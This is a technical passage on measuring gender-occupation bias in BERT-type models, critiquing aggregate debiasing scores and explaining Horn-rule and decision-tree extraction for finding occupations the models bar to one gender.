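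The score barely responds to whether a job is mostly male or mostly female, but this is visible only in the breakdown. The average gap of 0.72 on its own suggests a strong lean towards women. In *The association of gender bias with BERT* (Bartl, 2021), the dissertation behind this work, Bartl says the planned debiasing of German BERT did not go ahead for this reason. The result is therefore evidence against using this measure in German, but it doesn't show that gender swapping fails there.

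### Low probabilities, high ranks

The finding by Doughman and colleagues that Auto-Debias makes gendered words much less probable but mostly keeps their order rests on two scores. For each of their 572 sexist sentences, they took the model's top 100 words for the blank and found the highest-ranked male word and the highest-ranked female word. One score is the average probability of these words. The other converts each word's position k in the list to a number between 0 and 1:

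normalised rank = (100 − k) ÷ 99

The top word scores 1 and the hundredth scores 0.

| Version | Probability, male | Probability, female | Normalised rank, male | Normalised rank, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| BERT, CDA | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.871 | 0.880 |
| BERT, Context-Debias | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.885 | 0.867 |
| BERT, Auto-Debias | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.756 | 0.724 |
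| ALBERT | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.858 | 0.824 |
| ALBERT, Auto-Debias | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.825 | 0.796 |

In BERT, Auto-Debias cut the probability of the male word by 92 percent and of the female word by 96 percent, but it cut their normalised ranks by only 13 and 16 percent. In ALBERT, the probabilities fell by at least 90 percent, but the ranks fell by less than 4 percent.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the rank score depends on the length of the list. A fall from 14th to 25th place lowers the score by 13 percent on a list of 100 words, but by only 1 percent on a list of 1,000. The positions are better evidence. A word in 25th place out of a vocabulary of 30,000 is still a likely guess.

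Looking only at the top 100 could also affect the result. If a sentence has no female word in the top 100, it has no female rank to include in the average. Suppose a female word is in tenth place in all of ten sentences before debiasing. Afterwards, it is 20th in five of them and 500th in the other five:

1. Before debiasing, the average normalised rank is 0.91.
2. Afterwards, only the five sentences with a match count, and the average is 0.81, a fall of 11 percent.
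3. If the other five counted as zero, the average would be 0.40, a fall of 56 percent.

Doughman and colleagues don't report how many sentences lost their gendered words in this way. If every sentence had a female word in BERT's top 100 before Auto-Debias, but only four fifths did afterwards, counting the missing words as zero would double the fall in the female score, from 16 to 33 percent. The cut-off makes the ranks look more stable than they are, by an unknown amount. It also hides some of the fall in probability, because the words that drop out are the least likely. In DiFair, BERT's top guess was still usually a gendered word after Auto-Debias, which suggests that the losses were not enormous, though DiFair's sentences stated a gender.

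In ALBERT after Auto-Debias, the average male and female ranks differed by only 0.03, but in single sentences they differed by as much as 0.62 in one direction and 0.72 in the other, or roughly 60 to 70 places.

These sentences concern sexism in general rather than occupations. A typical one is "Nobody likes a ___ who cries in public". A few do mention jobs, including one in which the writer can't stand a certain group as football announcers. After Auto-Debias, DistilBERT gave "guys" a probability of 0.0060 there and "girls" 0.0002. The gap is only 0.6 percentage points, but "guys" is 30 times as likely and ranks 5th, while "girls" ranks 65th. This is not obviously sexist, since the sentence is a complaint and the more likely word directs it at men. But if "he" had a probability of 0.0060 and "she" 0.0002 in every sentence like "___ is an engineer", the average gap would also be only 0.6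 percentage points, even though the model would almost never choose "she" over "he" for an engineer.

### Statistics for single occupations

The simplest solution is to publish the results for every occupation, with the male and female probabilities listed separately. Where a summary is necessary, the largest gap and the share of occupations past a threshold would expose the invented cases from the start of this section:

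| Invented model | Average absolute gap | Largest gap | Occupations with a gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two occupations at 0.98, 18 at zero | 0.098 | 0.98 | 10% |
| All 20 occupations at 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0% |
| Two occupations at −0.96, two at 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 100% |

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to report several. Thresholds should also apply to the ratio between the pronouns as well as the difference, because of cases like the football announcers. Touileb and colleagues' normative score, with limits of 45 and 55 percent, is one such statistic.

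The largest gap needs a margin of error when it comes from a task with a limited number of test examples. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of differences between groups come out too high on average, because chance makes groups look different even when a system treats them all alike. Imagine a classifier that recognises exactly 80 percent of women and men in all 28 occupations. With 50 women and 50 men per occupation in the test set, the largest gap would still typically be about 18 points. For the variance between groups, the expected excess has a simple form:

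expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the result. Lum and colleagues found that calculating the margin of error by resampling requires a further correction. In their test on census data, the uncorrected figures indicated clear differences in true positive rate between racial and age groups, but the corrected ones were compatible with no difference.

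Pronoun probabilities have this problem in a different form. A model gives the same probabilities every time for the same sentence, but the results depend on which sentences are chosen. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded a template that links people with positive traits and applied Kurita's score to RoBERTa. The share of traits that leaned male was 22 percent with "is", 67 percent with "was" and 6 percent with "can be described as". They also reworded the inference test for occupations, from "An accountant ate a bagel" to "A bagel was eaten by an accountant". The difference between female and male words changed from −0.114 to 0.175, reversing the direction of the bias.

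Researchers should therefore report how much each occupation's gap varies between templates. Consider two invented occupations, each tested in ten sentences:

| Occupation | Gap in each sentence | Average gap | Sentences that favour "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 0.05 in all ten | 0.05 | 0 of 10 |
| Cook | 0.60 in five, −0.50 in five | 0.05 | 5 of 10 |

Someone looking for the largest gap would focus on the cook, but only the plumber is closed to women, because the model never gives "she" a higher probability than "he" for that job. The difference is slight and might do little harm in a system that uses the probabilities themselves, but a system that always picks the likelier pronoun would call every plumber "he".

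A model that never prefers "she" for plumbers in ten sentences might still do so in others. If it preferred "she" in a tenth of all suitable sentences, ten chosen at random would all favour "he" 35 percent of the time. With 51 sentences, as in Hossain and colleagues' test, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time. These figures assume that the sentences are independent, and sentences built from templates such as "dreams of being" and "is determined to be" probably aren't. A convincing test for closed occupations needs sentences that differ in more than their wording, for example in the worker's age, location or time period. Methods for extracting logical rules from a model can vary such conditions systematically.

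## Logical rules that bar a gender from an occupation

To show that a model never prefers "she" for bankers, a researcher has to vary the rest of the sentence and look for an exception. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, automated this search. Their program tests a masked language model on many sentences and summarises its pronouns in rules such as

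nurse ∧ male → false

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". A rule that ends in "false" describes a combination that never occurs. Here, the model never predicts "he" for a nurse, whatever birth period and continent the sentence gives. Blum and colleagues found this occupation-gender exclusion in all four models they tested.

None of the four models had been debiased, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a debiased one. The experiment therefore shows how to find exclusions but not whether debiasing removes them.

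### Horn rules

A Horn rule has any number of conditions joined by "and", and at most one conclusion:

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → q

The conclusion q of a Horn rule is either a single statement or "false". For example, "lawyer ∧ female → Australia" means the model picks "she" for a lawyer only if the sentence gives Australia as the birthplace. A rule with "or" in its conclusion, such as "female → nurse or dancer", is not a Horn rule. This restriction lets a computer quickly work out everything that follows from a set of rules.

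### Turning pronouns into yes or no

The program describes a person with 26 variables, each of which is true or false. They cover five birth periods, nine places, ten occupations and two genders. At most one variable in each group is true. If no place is true, for instance, the sentence has "an unknown place" instead. The program puts everything except the gender into a sentence:

"___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer."

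In this test, which researchers call a membership query, a description that includes "female" is accepted if the model fills the blank with "she" and rejected if it fills it with "he". In a sentence about a nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, one model gave "she" a probability of 78.6 percent and "he" 7.0 percent, so a description of a male nurse with these details would be rejected.

An equivalence query checks whether the rules found so far match the model's choices in every case. A neural network can't answer this directly, so the program generates a batch of random descriptions and compares the rules with the model on each one. If they agree on the whole batch, the program stops. Otherwise it uses the disagreement, called a counterexample, to correct the rules:

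- If the model rejects a description that the rules allow, the program adds a rule or makes an existing one more general.
- If the model accepts a description that the rules forbid, the program weakens or removes the rules that forbid it.

### An example with two occupations

Suppose there are only two occupations, nurse and lawyer, and two birthplaces, Europe and Australia. Suppose also that a model picks "she" for all nurses and for lawyers born in Australia, and "he" for all other lawyers. Descriptions without a gender count as accepted, because no pronoun can contradict them. The program starts with no rules, so it allows everything.

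| Step | Description tested | Model's pronoun | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse, male, Europe | she | nurse ∧ male ∧ Europe → false |
| 2 | Nurse, male, Australia | she | nurse ∧ male → false |
| 3 | Lawyer, female, Europe | he | nurse ∧ male → false; lawyer ∧ female ∧ Europe → false |
| 4 | Lawyer, female, no place | he | nurse ∧ male → false; lawyer ∧ female → false |
| 5 | Lawyer, female, Australia | she | nurse ∧ male → false; lawyer ∧ female → Australia |

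In step 2, the program keeps what the two rejected descriptions share, "nurse" and "male", and tests the model on these with the place left unknown. The model picks "she" again, so the program drops "Europe" from the rule.

Step 4 produces an overly broad rule because the program has not yet tested a female lawyer born in Australia. Step 5 corrects it. If the random batches had never included such a lawyer, the program would have wrongly reported that the model never picks "she" for lawyers.

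### Why the program looks for a Horn envelope

A model's choices may not fit Horn rules exactly. Suppose the invented model also picks "he" whenever the sentence gives no occupation. It would then reject the description "female" on its own but accept the descriptions "female nurse born in Europe" and "female lawyer born in Australia".

No Horn rule can forbid the first description while allowing the other two. Such a rule would need a conclusion that is true of both women but not already part of the description "female", and the two women have nothing in common beyond being female. A rule with "or" in its conclusion, such as "female → nurse or lawyer", could forbid the first description and allow the others.

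The original algorithm, which Dana Angluin, Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt published in 1992, can run forever on such a model. It adds a rule against a rejected description, removes the rule when accepted descriptions contradict it, and later encounters the same rejected description again. Blum and colleagues solve this by keeping a list of accepted descriptions. If a rejected description is exactly what some of the accepted ones have in common, no Horn rule can forbid it, so the program records it separately using a rule with "or".

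The result is the Horn envelope, the smallest set of Horn rules that implies every Horn rule that holds for the model. The envelope allows every description the model accepts, but may also allow some the model rejects. It also implies every rule that completely bars a gender from an occupation, because such rules, like "nurse ∧ male → false", are Horn rules.

With exact answers to both kinds of query, the new algorithm always finishes and finds the envelope. The number of equivalence queries is at most proportional to

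n × (r + k)

Here n is the number of variables, r is the number of rules in the envelope, and k is the number of descriptions that the envelope allows but the model rejects. The algorithm is fast if k is small, but k can grow exponentially with n. Blum and colleagues prove that an algorithm fast in every case would also solve a more general problem of learning logical formulas, which is known to be hard.

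### What the rules showed in BERT and RoBERTa

Blum and colleagues tested the smaller and larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They began with 60 occupations that earlier research had identified as the most gender-biased in the smaller BERT, and measured the average pronoun gap for each using details of real people from the database Wikidata. They then chose ten with a clear bias, classing nurses, dancers, singers and fashion designers as female-leaning, and priests, footballers, bankers, lawyers, mathematicians and diplomats as male-leaning.

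The program ran ten times per model at each of three limits, 50, 100 and 200 equivalence queries. The table summarises the rules that appeared in at least seven of the ten runs with 200 queries. "No men" means the model never picks "he", and the places are birthplaces.

| Occupation | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | Smaller RoBERTa | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | No men | No men | No men | No men |
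| Priest, footballer, banker, mathematician | No women | No women | No women | No women |
| Lawyer | No women | Women only from Australia | No women | No women |
| Diplomat | No women | No women | No women | Women only from Oceania |
| Dancer | No men from Europe, North America or South America | No men | No men from Africa or Oceania | No men |
| Fashion designer | No women born 1875–1951 | Men only if born before 1875 in the Americas | No men from Australia | No men |
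| Singer | No reliable rule | No men | No women born 1951–1970 | No men born 1951–1970 |

The exclusions for nurses, priests, footballers, bankers and mathematicians appeared in all ten runs for every model. They have no time condition, so they cover people born after 1970 as well as those born before 1875. The historical exclusion of women from many professions therefore can't justify them. Some churches still ordain only men, which may partly explain the rule for priests, but there is no similar explanation for mathematicians or bankers.

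Some occupations are almost closed to one gender. Each occupation has 60 sentences, including those with an unknown period or place. In the larger BERT, the two rules for male fashion designers leave only one sentence in which the model could pick "he". A count of complete exclusions would treat this occupation as open to men, so it would help to also report how often the model picks each pronoun.

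The rules can also reveal a bias that depends on birth period. For singers born between 1951 and 1970, the smaller RoBERTa never picks "she" and the larger one never picks "he". An average over all periods could hide either pattern. A University of Bergen master's thesis, *Investigating Biases in Rules Extracted from Language Models*, compares rule extraction with ordinary templates in BERT and RoBERTa. It reports that both methods find similar biases, but the rules also give insight into more complex relationships between attributes.

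Some of the exceptions probably reflect quirks of wording. The larger RoBERTa can pick "she" for a diplomat born in "Oceania" but not for one born in "Australia", although Australia is usually considered part of Oceania. Knowledge about diplomats seems unlikely to explain this difference.

### Whether women face more exclusions than men

Blum and colleagues conclude that bias against women is more common in these models than bias against men. The two smaller models exclude women from all six male-leaning occupations but completely exclude men only from nursing.

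However, the program compares the raw probabilities of "he" and "she" and does not correct for a general lean towards "he", as Kurita's method does. Such a lean would produce more rules that exclude women and fewer that exclude men, even if the model's stereotypes about men and women were equally strong.

The researchers also asked whether occupations are linked more often to gender than to birth period or place. With 100 queries, nearly all the reliable rules mentioned only occupation and gender. The design partly guarantees this result, because the model accepts one of the two genders for any combination of occupation, period and place, so a rule such as "nurse → Europe" can never hold. The researchers also chose the occupations for their strong gender bias. The results still show that these occupations affect the pronoun more than birth period or place does.

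### How long the search takes and whether it is needed

One run on a smaller model took about 1 hour with 50 equivalence queries, 3 hours with 100 and 12 to 13 hours with 200. The larger models took about 2, 5 and 15 hours for the same numbers of queries. Because 100 queries usually found the same main rules, Blum and colleagues recommend repeating the shorter search rather than running fewer long ones.

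The shorter search can exaggerate an exclusion, though. With 100 queries, seven of the ten runs on the larger RoBERTa produced the rule that the model picks "he" for singers only if they were born before 1875. With 200 queries, this rule appeared in fewer than seven runs, and a much weaker one, covering only singers born between 1951 and 1970, appeared in at least seven. The longer search probably found male singers born in other periods.

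The template in this experiment allows only 660 different sentences, from six options for the period, ten for the place and eleven for the occupation, counting the unknown values. A computer could test a model on all of them in minutes and establish with certainty which exclusions hold for this template, so a search was not necessary. Query learning is more useful when there are too many combinations to check, such as the 10²⁰ sentences that 20 attributes with ten values each would produce.

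### What the rules leave out

Like the stereotype scores, a rule doesn't measure how much more probability the model assigns to one pronoun than the other. This is a particular problem when testing debiased models, because debiasing often makes the two probabilities nearly but not exactly equal.

The experiment also used only one template, although Blum and colleagues present their method partly as a response to how sensitive templates are to wording. The occupation, period and place vary, but every sentence has the form "was born … in … and is a …". The ten occupations were selected for their bias, so we can't use the results to estimate how common exclusions are across all occupations. Like most research in this field, the experiment covers only two genders.

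The rules describe a model's outputs but not how it produces them. In *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples*, Ozaki similarly notes that decision trees extracted from a model approximate its overall behavior but do not explain its internal workings. Debiasing could therefore remove an exclusion from the rules while leaving the model's representations gendered.

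### Decision trees with a probabilistic guarantee

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, a later study by Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, uses decision trees instead of Horn rules. A decision tree is a series of questions whose answers lead to a prediction. The first question might be whether a person is a nurse, the second whether they were born before 1875, and the prediction would be a pronoun.

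Tree-building algorithms usually begin with the question that best separates the "he" sentences from the "she" sentences, so the first question shows which attribute matters most. If the branch for nurses leads straight to "she", the tree predicts that the model never picks "he" for a nurse.

An extracted tree may not match the model exactly. Ozaki and colleagues therefore use the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which limits how often the two are likely to disagree. In the simplest case, the tree agrees with the model on all m randomly chosen sentences used to build it. If there are H possible trees, the disagreement rate on new sentences chosen in the same way is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

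m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

If there are a million possible trees, 337 sentences are enough to be 95 percent confident that the disagreement rate is at most 5 percent. Ozaki and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to trees that get some of the original sentences wrong. Their algorithm, TREPAC, uses this extended bound. They tested it on BERT-type models in an experiment based on the one with Horn rules.

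The guarantee applies to the average over all sentences, so, like an aggregate bias score, it can hide errors concentrated in one occupation. A tree could meet the guarantee with errors in 5 percent of the 660 sentences, or 33, and all 33 could be among the 60 sentences on nurses. A single exception that opens an occupation to men makes up only 0.15 percent of the sentences. To confirm an exclusion, a researcher would need a separate guarantee for each occupation or would have to check every sentence.

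### The missing test of debiased models

Two 2025 papers apply related methods to large language models, but neither tests whether a debiased masked model still excludes a gender from an occupation. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?* compares methods, including rule extraction, for detecting biases that researchers deliberately put into the models. *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, by Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues, uses queries to extract structured knowledge from the models.

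Some debiasing studies have measured the size of the bias for individual occupations. Lan and colleagues tested HEIMAT on "This nurse works in a famous hospital and ___ is professional" and on the same sentence with "doctor". The gap between "he" and "she" shrank considerably for both jobs. Hossain and colleagues examined many more occupations and masked the occupation instead of the gendered word, which they consider a stronger test of how gender affects the model's predictions. These results don't show whether a debiased model still ranks the same pronoun higher in every sentence about an occupation.

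A gap can shrink a lot without changing which pronoun is more likely. The table shows the range of log₂(P(he) ÷ P(she)), the log ratio used in MALoR, over 60 sentences for two occupations in an invented model. A positive value means "he" is more likely.

| Version | Footballer | Nurse | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 to 4 | −2 to 1 | Women from football |
| Every value divided by 10 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.1 | Women from football |
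| 3 subtracted from every value | −1 to 1 | −5 to −2 | Men from nursing |

Dividing every value by 10 reduces the average absolute value by 90 percent, but "he" remains more likely than "she" for footballers in all 60 sentences. Subtracting 3 from every value removes the rule that bars women from football but creates one that bars men from nursing. Auto-Debias may have an effect closer to dividing the values, since it mostly preserved the order of gendered words in Doughman and colleagues' test. If it also preserves the order of "he" and "she", every rule that bars a gender from an occupation will remain.

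A proper test could work like this:

1. Debias several copies of BERT that started from different random weights, using each of the main methods that change word predictions. Give other copies the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, to separate the effect of debiasing from that of further training.
2. Measure each copy's average absolute pronoun gap and its scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.
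3. Test the 60 professions that Bartl and colleagues used, which include balanced ones, with every period and place in ten differently worded templates. This makes 36,000 sentences per model, few enough to check them all. Some of the professions should be absent from the text used for debiasing.
4. Count the exclusions at several thresholds, for example when one pronoun is more likely in every sentence, and when it is at least twice as likely in every sentence.
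5. Record the combined probability of "he" and "she", and test sentences that state a gender, to check for lost knowledge of factual gender.

If a model had good aggregate scores but still rated one pronoun at least twice as likely as the other in every sentence about some occupations, this would be strong evidence that the scores miss serious exclusions. Exclusions with tiny margins would matter less. Comparing the lists of exclusions before and after debiasing would also reveal any new ones. Rule extraction could then condense the 36,000 results into a short list, including partial exclusions such as "lawyer ∧ female → Australia".
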